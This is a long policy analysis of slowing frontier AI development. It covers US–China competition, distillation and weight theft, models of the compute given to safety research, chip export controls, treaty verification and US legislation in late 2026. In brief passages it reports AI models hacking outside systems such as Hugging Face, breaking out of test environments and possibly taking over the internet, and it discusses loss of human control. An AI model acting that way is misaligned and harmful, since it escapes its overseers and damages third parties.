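The calculations so far assume that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress, but there is good reason to doubt this. If American companies do research 1.9 times as fast and none of their progress reaches China, their lead should have grown rapidly. Yet Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Either the speed advantage is smaller than Parrack's figure or too recent to have widened the lead much, or a lot of American progress spreads to China.

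tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, separate the homegrown part of Chinese capability from the part that comes from the US. The homegrown part rests on domestic compute, talent and data. The rest comes from smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, returning researchers, purchased training environments and the use of American models in research. For pacing, they argue, what counts is how large the gap would be if the US slowed down.

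A simple model shows why the division matters. Let *G* be the present gap in months, *r* the fraction of its old speed at which the US continues, and *d* the share of Chinese progress that depends on American progress and slows with it. Suppose both countries would otherwise advance at the same rate. After *t* months the gap is

*G* − (1 − *d*)(1 − *r*)*t* months.

If the gap starts at seven months and the US halves its speed, the gap shrinks within a year to one month if *d* is zero, or four months if *d* is a half. China's dependence on the US therefore delays the loss of the US lead but does not prevent it, unless all Chinese progress comes from the US. The model is also too favourable to the US towards the end, because Chinese developers have less to gain from copying once they have nearly caught up.

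There is strong evidence that distillation is common. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters found that Chinese developers are using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways to train their own models, partly to offset the shortage of chips. Such documents can show that developers distil models, but not how many months it saves them, so *d* remains a guess. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because its effect is plausibly large and companies could do something about it.

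A research cap could even make distillation easier, since it moves compute to serving customers, some of whom may be distillers. But the models they copied would improve more slowly.

Theft could end the American lead much faster. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, describes how the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts. Intelligence agencies have far greater resources than a startup, though the break-in does not show that a foreign government has stolen a frontier model's weights. Harjas argues that American companies should not advance the frontier until they can resist such agencies, because the theft of an automated researcher would leave them with no lead to use for safety work. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can copy it overnight.

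One of the better national security arguments for slowing down is that a slower company has less worth stealing and more time to protect it. This depends on the company using the time for security, as Anthropic did when it postponed pre-training. Otherwise, the same weights would be exposed for longer.

### Who should pay for more safety research

Gan's economic model accounts for the service that customers lose when a company moves compute to safety research, a loss that the strategic arguments mostly leave out. It covers one company's progress from the first AI model that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human experts in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months, with half the company's compute used for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for serving customers. The company's total compute doubles every six months.

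The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. At each moment the rate of danger is

λ = [*h* + *k* × *v*] × e^(−*S*).

*h* is the danger per month of having a model at the present level, *k* is the danger of each step up in capability, and *v* is the speed of progress. *S* is the amount of safety knowledge, which reduces both kinds of danger. If the rate adds up to *H* over the period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). Slower progress means fewer steps per month but more months at each level, so it lowers total danger only if safety knowledge grows enough in the extra time.

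Gan caps customers' losses at 11.5 per cent of the service they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months of average service. If the company shifts a constant share of compute from customers to safety research, safety research can take nearly 15 per cent of the total, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 58 per cent. It falls to 51 per cent if the company starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and cuts that to 5 per cent by the time it is halfway to the final capability level. Starting high works better because early knowledge protects against all the later danger, and customers lose less early on, when models are weaker and compute is scarcer.

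In a second case, Gan starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the same approach lowers it to 14 per cent. The two results show the same effect, because *H* falls by almost half in both.

The company could instead take the extra safety compute from capability research. Each percentage point moved this way delays the final model by about three days, and reduces danger by about a quarter more than a point taken from customers, because safety knowledge has longer to build up before each new level. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will release when it ends. Taking the extra safety compute from customers sacrifices less in Gan's main case if they could use all of that released compute at once, but capability research should contribute too if they could use none of it.

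That answer changes when research takes up more than about 64 per cent of a company's compute. The smaller loss then comes from taking compute from capability research, regardless of what customers can use later. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, and Gan concludes that its extra safety compute should come from slowing capability work. The 73 per cent includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64 per cent. Still, the finding makes the model more favourable to a research cap than its headline result suggests.

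Most of the inputs are assumptions, and they affect different results.

| Input | Gan's main assumption | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Danger at full speed | 75 per cent, from an AI Futures Project example | The level of risk, but not who should pay |
| Value of safety research | High enough that a 12-month pause would cut the risk to 40 per cent | The size of the fall in risk; if the value is very low, slowing research protects less than taking compute from customers |
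| Value of service to customers | Rises with the square root of the service they get | Who should pay |
| Danger after the final model | None | The level of risk, but hardly who should pay; if danger continues, one of Gan's fixed rules leaves a 99 per cent risk |

Gan calls the results a conditional scenario, not an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The model accounts for rivals only by requiring that no capability arrive more than 12 months late. It can therefore compare the tradeoffs one company could make for safety, but it cannot show whether the US could tolerate the delay.

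### The stock of unused compute

Opponents of a pause argued in 2023 that it would backfire. They expected chips to keep getting better and cheaper while training stopped, leaving companies with a large stock of unused compute (an "overhang") when the pause ended. Capabilities would then jump, with little time to notice and correct problems. They also expected safety research to stagnate without new models to study, and development to continue in secret or move to countries with looser rules.

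If a company's compute grows 2.2-fold a year, it would end a one-year pause with 2.2 times as much as it had at the start. By the square-root rule, its research would then be about one and a half times as fast as before. This speedup would be noticeable but not explosive, though a pause of several years would make it much larger. A research cap also builds up compute for later research, because the company can move chips from customers back to research when the cap ends. The jump in research speed should be smaller than after a full pause, since some research has continued, and a government could spread it out by raising the cap in stages.

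Supporters of a pause reply that a proper one would also restrict new chips and would end only when there was broad agreement on safety. That would prevent the overhang, but the policy would be much more intrusive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses the same basic model as Gan, treats compute as growing throughout a pause but lets safety research continue. Compute growth might slow even without chip restrictions, because a company that cannot use its chips for research will eventually buy fewer.

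Gan's model does not refute the overhang objection, which is that steps up in capability are more dangerous when they come quickly. In the model, a faster restart can reduce total danger because the company spends fewer months at each dangerous level. But this result depends on the assumption that each step is equally dangerous however quickly it comes.

The worry that a pause would stall safety research has weakened since 2023, when a pause would have left researchers with GPT-4. Today's models can carry out long projects and break out of test environments, which gives researchers plenty to study. A pause could still leave them unprepared for problems that appear only in more capable systems. Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* that even someone who cares only about catastrophic risk should oppose a pause, because the versions governments are most likely to adopt would set safety back.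 That argument is about bad implementation, so it applies less to a narrow cap that lets testing and safety work continue.

### Attackers and incumbents

The Cato Institute (2026) drew a different lesson from the attack on Hugging Face. It accepted that loss of control is a serious concern, especially during testing, but wanted companies to build better test environments instead of pausing. It argued that a pause would take the technological lead away from defenders and eventually let attackers catch up.

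The danger is real if foreign developers keep improving and publishing their models while American models stop improving. It is smaller under a research cap, because American models would still improve, though more slowly, and customers, including defenders, would have more compute to run them. Better test environments would help under either policy, so they are a weak argument against slowing down.

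Others object that a pause would protect the companies that already dominate the market. The Daily Wire's opinion article *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* calls Sanders's proposal a "regulatory moat" for today's leading AI companies. It compares the proposal with India's "License Raj", the decades of industrial licensing in which big businesses hired lawyers, cultivated officials and turned their permits into an advantage. Instead of a pause, it argues for guardrails on the largest frontier models, autonomous systems with internet access and AI tools connected to biological laboratories.

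A halt to all advanced development could well protect the leading companies from competition. They would keep selling the best models while newcomers could not build better ones, and a later review process would be easier for companies with large legal departments. The heads of several leading companies have called for pacing, which is as consistent with sincere concern about safety as with a wish for that protection.

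The effect of a cap on research compute depends on which companies it covers. If every company may use up to 15 per cent of its compute for research, a company with five times as much compute as a rival can still use five times as much for research, so the ranking stays largely the same. California's SB 27 would instead exempt smaller developers, which would give them a chance to catch up but weaken the limit on AI progress.

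## Export controls in a US-China agreement to slow down

An American slowdown can last only as long as the American lead, unless China slows down too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody restrained the rest of the world, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. Anyone who hopes for an agreement with China has to decide what to do about chip controls in the meantime, since the controls could make China either more or less willing to negotiate.

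### Chips as a bargaining counter

The case for keeping the controls is that a country has more reason to agree to stop racing when it is losing. China is short of advanced chips, so Washington could offer them in return for limits on AI development. If it lifted the controls beforehand, it would have much less to offer. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly argued that selling H200 chips to China would disrupt the AI race far less if Washington limited how many were sold and used each shipment as leverage.

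However, a large lead also makes the leader less willing to stop. Suppose that a country expects to win the race with probability *p*, that winning is worth *w* and losing costs *w*, and that racing also brings an expected loss *R* from catastrophe. Racing is then worth

*w*(2*p* − 1) − *R*.

If *w* is 100 and China has a 20 per cent chance of winning, racing is worth −60 − *R* to China and 60 − *R* to the United States. China should accept an agreement that leaves both countries as well off as they are today, but the United States should accept it only if *R* is above 60. At even odds, both should accept if *R* is above zero. Chip controls that widen the American lead therefore make an agreement depend more on how much American leaders fear a catastrophe. An agreement that preserved part of the lead would be easier for Washington to accept but harder for Beijing.

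Beijing also objects to the controls themselves. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China's Foreign Ministry published in October 2023, opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. A Chinese negotiator might see lifting the controls as righting a wrong rather than as a concession that deserves something in return.

If the controls speed up China's own chipmaking, as some critics argue, they reduce the value of an American offer to ease them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls backfire by speeding up a rival's innovation, while lax ones let evasion continue. In 2026, Beijing let into mainland China only a small share of the H200s that Washington had approved, which suggests that the offer is already worth less than China's chip shortage implies.

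The United States could offer chips without offering the machines that make them. Chips last only a few years, so a country that depends on imports has a continuing reason to honour the agreement. Chipmaking machines would let it produce chips for many years after leaving the agreement. For this reason, MIRI's draft presumes approval for chip sales between members but requires the United States and China to agree on every sale of chipmaking equipment. China would get chips but would still depend on foreign suppliers, which it has been trying to stop doing.

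Lifland would instead have the United States start with a concession by pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. The US would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. It would then go as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. Pausing first counters the suspicion that the US wants only China to slow down. But the plan works better if the chip controls stay in place during the talks, because the pause would already be shrinking the American lead.

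### What the draft agreements would ban and allow

The MIRI draft is the most detailed of the three proposals below. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the two governments make a deal and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group's announcement calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, and says superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The Secure Chips Agreement, proposed by the researcher Haydn Belfield, would be a counterpart to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for the most advanced AI chips.

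| | MIRI draft | Plan A | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main restriction | No training above 10²⁴ operations; no research that materially advances towards superintelligence | A delay to superintelligence, with slower progress in algorithms | Limits on the spread of the most advanced chips |
| Chips it tracks | Every cluster stronger than 16 H100s | All AI chips | The most advanced AI chips |
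| What it still permits | Existing models, smaller training runs and specialised AI | More data centres, and AI development that outsiders can examine | AI development under national rules based on compute |

MIRI's draft combines export controls with limits on internal development. Members would by default refuse to sell AI chips to non-members, so a country would have to join to keep buying them. Inside member countries, training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list. The draft also bans further training of existing models beyond 10²³ operations, because the weights of many large models are already public. It needs few rules on release, since the training limits would prevent anyone from building a dangerous new model.

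Existing export law could hinder inspections under the agreement. Members would have to show the agreement's technical staff all the code and data for a monitored run. If US law controls that code, showing it to a Chinese inspector in California is a deemed export, so BIS would have to license the inspection or Congress would have to exempt it. The draft mentions the deemed-export rule only as a tool for restricting research.

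The research restrictions are the most controversial part of the draft. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but argue that a limit on compute would not last without them. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, in just over two years a training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what now takes 10²⁵. To enforce the restrictions, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, which makes enforcement more practical.

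Plan A instead lets the stock of computers grow, slows algorithmic progress and requires companies to let outsiders understand how they train their models. One commenter on the announcement objected that this openness would spread any much more efficient algorithm. Another replied that if only the two governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it without the other noticing. One contributor to the plan would prefer to restrict the supply of compute heavily and let algorithms improve, and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years.

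The growth in compute would be dangerous if the deal collapsed. If each side doubled its chips every year, both would have 32 times as many after five years and could race much faster. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* rates a breakdown as a bigger risk than secret projects. It calls for measures taken in advance to make arms control easier after a breakdown, which it names "mutually assured compute destruction". MIRI's draft would let the United States and China cap chip production for the same reason.

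A forum post also titled *AI 2040* objects that Plan A is incomplete, because it explains in detail how governments would monitor all computing but has no procedure for deciding what to allow. The MIRI draft has such a procedure, but it could easily deadlock because the United States and China would both have to agree to any new policy, and either could veto the technical staff's decisions. In an emergency, the staff's director could lower the compute limits immediately, but only for thirty days.

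### Finding the chips and watching them

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, including MIRI's draft, selected for their detailed enforcement measures. It groups similar measures and sorts them by purpose: stopping misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips from going unmonitored, and finding hidden chips.

Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors, and seven include a register of chip locations. Six would track chip production, and six would allow challenge inspections, in which one country demands to see a suspicious site in another. Only three include export controls on AI chips, and only MIRI's draft would consolidate chips into monitored data centres. The other five proposals do not necessarily reject export controls, since several of the documents cover only verification methods. The high counts also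 overstate how widely independent groups agree, because MIRI staff wrote two of the proposals and Koopmanschap helped write another.

Four of the proposals set a limit on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The limit largely determines how small a hidden data centre inspectors have to find. The table assumes, as MIRI does, that the chips do 8-bit arithmetic at half their rated speed.

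| H100s in a hidden site | What an observer could see | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A huge building and power supply | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Unusually large cooling equipment | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Coolers like those on a hotel or supermarket | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container | 4 months | 320 years |

Satellites can reliably spot data centres down to about 10,000 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, but this figure comes from a single study and assumes nobody is hiding the site. A training run at a site just too small for satellites to find could exceed MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is much easier to police, but it allows runs a thousand times larger.

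Members of MIRI's draft agreement would have to rely mainly on records. Within 120 days, each would declare every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, with the location and serial numbers of its chips. The draft exempts smaller clusters because 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Members would then update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres could stay in place under private ownership, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely.

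The register's accuracy depends on how much each country knows about its existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips. They think further work could identify many of the rest but would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Smuggling makes chips harder to trace because it leaves few reliable sales records. Chips that China buys under licence are therefore better for a later agreement than chips it smuggles, because inspectors know the licensed chips exist.

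New chips are easier to track. TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced processors, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Monitors could record each chip at the factory and track it through testing and packaging to its data centre. Under the MIRI draft, a factory that could not be monitored would have to stop making AI chips, which would affect China's own factories most.

Checks built into the chips would reduce the need for inspectors. To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a round trip of *t* seconds puts the chip within

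*c* × *t*/2

of the server, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after four thousandths of a second means that the chip is no more than 600 kilometres away. Other designs would count a chip's operations or switch it off unless an authority kept renewing its licence.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 such measures by how ready they were in April 2026. Governments could already use physical inspections, power monitoring and cloud companies' records. Chip registers and software location checks needed some engineering but no fundamental research. Reliable counters on the chip, cryptographic proof of what a company trained, and off-switches all still needed research and development. The paper counts these less mature measures among those a treaty needs most.

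A country that owns the chips can also tamper with them. The paper argues that the checks do not have to be tamper-proof if tampering leaves evidence, as with the seals nuclear inspectors use. Even a government would struggle to alter thousands of chips one at a time. It could do more damage by planting a flaw during design or manufacturing. China has more reason to worry about this, since American companies design most of the chips.

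China has already objected to similar tracking. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 chip, and its notice cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. If Washington imposes tracking as an export condition, it may therefore be harder to include the same technology in a treaty. A design that both countries could inspect, with servers in both, would have a better chance of being accepted.

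### How long governments could still do this

These methods depend on conditions that may not last. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) identified 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and sorted them into four groups. Chips could spread too widely to track. Better algorithms, or training spread across many small sites, could make compute limits ineffective. A company could build a model that is dangerous merely to run. Politics could also prevent governments from restraining AI, for example because people come to depend on it or because states refuse inspections.

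Some of these changes would be much harder to reverse than others. Barnett thinks it is almost impossible to undo algorithmic progress or the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, but that governments could reverse a refusal of inspections. If a dangerous model were created, inspectors would have to watch small clusters as well as large data centres, because a few chips are enough to run it. The company could delete the model, but no one knows how to prove to another country that no copy remains.

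A limit set today could last several years or hardly any time, depending mainly on how fast algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A cluster of 16 H100s now needs two years to train a model with 10²⁴ operations. If the factor is 3, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about 80 days two years from now, and if it is 60, in about 12 days only a year from now.

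Barnett does not say when the window will close and doubts that anyone could recognise the point of no return in advance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that the concentration of chipmaking will stop giving governments enough leverage between about 2032 and 2036. It also cites an estimate that on-chip checks would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work had started in April 2026, the checks would come into wide use between late 2031 and the spring of 2034, so they could easily arrive too late. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic and think engineers could add checks to existing chips in one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were.

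People disagree about how soon companies will be able to train frontier models without large data centres. Startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. But Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest such run at about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale. It also cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, which no government could use secretly. These figures are reassuring if the limit on training is close to the frontier. But if a frontier run takes 10²⁷ operations, a run at 0.1 per cent of that scale would already reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴.

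Barnett helped write MIRI's draft and uses a similar scheme to decide what would count as losing control. Governments that accepted weaker guarantees, such as legal liability for AI companies, would depend less on tracking every chip. Still, much of what Barnett recommends for now would be useful under almost any policy: finding existing chips, combating smuggling, funding research on monitoring, and encouraging small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips.

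Barnett also wants to keep chipmaking equipment from spreading. Controls on the machines are easier to defend on these grounds than controls on the chips, because a licensed chip in a known data centre does little to spread chipmaking. But such a chip would add to the compute China could use if no agreement followed.

### What governments have agreed so far

The two governments have started with communication. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to check this. A US-China hotline for AI incidents was announced in September 2026. It could help if an AI system from one country attacked computers in the other. After Hugging Face reported the July break-in, OpenAI took five days to say that its model was responsible. If a similar attack hit a Chinese bank, a call from Washington might stop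 Beijing from treating an accident as deliberate. But a hotline does not limit what either country builds, and each side has to trust what the other tells it.

On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a broader agreement among nations that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Independent checks could be a first step towards inspections if the compact defines who carries them out and what the checkers may see.

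In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which the Chinese government suggested basing in Shanghai. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. This emphasis on access fits the part of MIRI's draft that would let members buy chips, but fits poorly with the part that would give the United States a veto over chipmaking machines.

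## Which restrictions survived the bargaining, September to December 2026

With no international agreement, any new restraint on American AI companies in the autumn of 2026 had to come from the federal government or the states. By early December, Congress was close to writing stricter chip controls into law. Government review before release was still voluntary, and no American legislature had limited how much research the companies could do or how soon they could use their own models in that research.

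### What company leaders and politicians asked for

In mid-September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the whole industry to slow down. He thought the idea had "made little sense" in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He now supported it because AI was speeding up the building of AI and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents with similar faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

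In a second essay, published in November, Amodei still opposed a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose its benefits, and he believed companies could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Instead of a pause, he outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a wait before companies use new models in research. The government could block a release or an internal deployment, but only through a "well-defined administrative process" (quoted by Lifland). Anthropic had received such an order in June without that kind of process.

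Both essays fit a plan that keeps the chip controls. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic likewise argues that America's task is largely to avoid squandering its advantage. The controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the company also has a commercial reason to support them.

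*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the September essay. Musk's support is hard to interpret, since he had signed the 2023 pause letter but reportedly opposed even a voluntary review in May. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Staying private does not slow a company's research, though it may reduce pressure from shareholders.

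Other proposals went much further, including the Sanders-Casar bill to ban superintelligence, announced in September. On December 6, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called for an immediate pause on the most advanced models, on new data centres and on sales of powerful chips to China. *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026) describes this as one of the most sweeping proposals so far. Slotkin also wants a joint committee of both chambers on AI safety, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946, which could itself send bills to the House and the Senate, whereas most joint committees only study and report.

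The AI Futures Project supports most of Amodei's outline but thinks it falls well short. Lifland reads the November essay as implying that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks nobody is within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe, even with AI helping on the research, so the group wants to start with a pause.

| Who | Chips for China | Release | Work inside companies |
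|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Keep the controls | Government may block dangerous models | Waiting period of 60 to 90 days; no pause |
| Sanders and Casar | Controls as part of foreign policy | No deployment of superintelligence | Ban on superintelligence; halt to other advanced development |
| Slotkin | Stop sales of powerful chips | No separate rule proposed | Immediate pause on the most advanced models |
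| AI Futures Project | Slow China down if talks fail | Government may block dangerous models | Pause first, then an agreement with China |
| Nvidia | Looser controls | Voluntary commitments | Voluntary commitments |
| White House | Licences for some chips | Voluntary review | Voluntary commitments |

Everyone in the table who wants to slow American companies also wants to restrict China's chips, at least if talks fail. Many people who want America to race ahead also support restricting the chips. Jim Banks, the Republican senator who leads the AI OVERWATCH Act, can vote with Slotkin on Blackwell sales without sharing her view of AI research. Limits on research lack this second group of supporters, because people who mainly fear China tend to think such limits would help China.

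### What the White House refused and what it offered

Companies that slow down together risk breaking antitrust law. AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The headline indicates that the administration saw this as an attempt to keep out competitors.

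David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, had already told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down but should stop asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks refused to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also rejected any government approval process for models, arguing that product liability and market pressure already discipline the companies.

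Sacks told the companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it, but antitrust law might forbid such an agreement among competitors. His position is easier to defend if he meant that each company should decide alone, but then a company that slows down has to accept that the others may not.

By September 21, little more than a week after Amodei's essay, someone had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, alleging that they had coordinated to slow AI development and that this could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The suit doesn't prove that the companies made an agreement, but it does show that they could face years of litigation merely for appearing to coordinate, which makes their request for protection easier to understand.

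Safety cooperation could get some protection without a broad antitrust exemption. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked contributors whether a safety slowdown needs special treatment at all. The possibilities it raised included that existing law can already distinguish genuine, narrow safety cooperation from a cartel, and that the antitrust agencies could issue clearer guidance. Guidance would probably help more with shared tests and incident reports than with a joint limit on research.

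Liability would also leave much of the problem unsolved. It makes a company pay after its product has hurt someone, which gives the company a reason to take care with what it sells, but a model used only by the company's staff is not on sale. Hugging Face might have a claim against OpenAI on other grounds, but a court can award damages only after the harm, and no company could pay for a large enough disaster. Constantin points out that from December 9, 2026, the European Union treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims do not have to prove negligence. The EU also has its AI Act, however, so its example does not support relying on liability alone.

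On September 29, Trump gathered the heads of the main companies and presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", which in practice means no court or agency can enforce it. The same day, he vowed not to "stifle" AI and ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". If Congress adopted that usage, as he asked, a law against superintelligence would have to define the term very carefully to avoid covering all AI.

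Basu reports that Sacks treated the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The text mentions future "laws or regulations" vaguely enough for both men to accept it. The accord probably changed little at Anthropic, which had promised two weeks earlier to admit evaluators. Its weakness is that it relies on "self-policing", which depends on executives acting on internal warnings. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside such warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

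### The price of a federal law

Since 2025, AI companies have mainly wanted pre-emption from Congress, meaning a federal law that overrides state AI laws. They would rather follow one set of rules, especially a lenient one, than satisfy California, New York and Illinois separately.

Supporters of pre-emption at first offered almost nothing in exchange for it. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year bar on enforcing state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill, with no federal safety rules to replace them. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders then tried to put pre-emption into the annual defence bill, but failed. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California and New York kept theirs.

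By 2026, pre-empting state AI laws required larger concessions. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a federal framework that would override state laws for three years, drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about "dangers of advanced AI". In September, Senate negotiators were discussing stronger federal rules in exchange for overriding state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). AI companies would have a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm, and the government could block unsafe models.

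Those talks ran into trouble almost immediately. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported that the parties disagreed about how far to go and that Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had publicly raised concerns. Gold still considered the bill the most likely route to a federal AI law in 2026.

For people who want limits on research, the value of such a trade depends on what the states would otherwise do. Lifland's group hopes for about a year from California's SB 27 at best, and expects about two months from a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. On those figures, a federal law that guarantees the waiting period is worth about as much as a one-in-six chance (2 ÷ 12) of SB 27 working as hoped. Someone who thinks SB 27 has better odds than that should refuse the trade. The Senate draft, as Stan describes it, contains no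 waiting period.

The length of the override matters for the same reason. Most of Lifland's group expect AI to match the best human AI researchers during 2027. If they are right, a three-year override that began in early 2027 would block state limits for the whole period in which they could make a difference. If progress is slower, the states would regain their powers in time to use them.

SB 27 could therefore matter even if it never becomes law. The more likely California is to cap research, the more the companies would concede in exchange for a federal law that prevents it. This gives the bill's sponsors leverage over negotiations they aren't part of, although they may not like the concessions others use it to get.

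### Chip controls in the defence bill

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the armed forces, every year for more than half a century. Members try to attach unrelated measures to it because a president can't veto one of them without vetoing the whole bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated December 8, covers destroyers and fighter jets but also contains a water projects act and the Fix Our Forests Act.

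Three of the four chip bills are in the House's final version, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). They are the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would ban Blackwell sales to China for 18 months. The newspaper reported on December 9 that Congress was on track to pass them within days.

Nvidia had defeated a similar measure, the Gain AI Act of 2025, a year earlier. The act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Only the Senate's version of that year's defence bill included it, and negotiators left it out after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. Part of the idea returned a month later in a weaker form, as the promise H200 sellers have to make about American orders.

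Nvidia and its competitor AMD tried again in 2026. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the AI OVERWATCH Act had been part of the defence bill since July, and that by September both companies were asking the administration to get the chip provisions removed or softened. Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that corporate profit could override national security. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate's had only come through the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

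Such a difference gives opponents an opening, because negotiators merging the two versions can drop whatever only one side wants. This time the leaders of both chambers agreed to include the chip bills. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Tim Scott, whose Senate Banking Committee oversees export controls, gave the last approval needed. Both chambers still have to pass the merged text, which they usually do without amendments, since any change would send it back to the other chamber.

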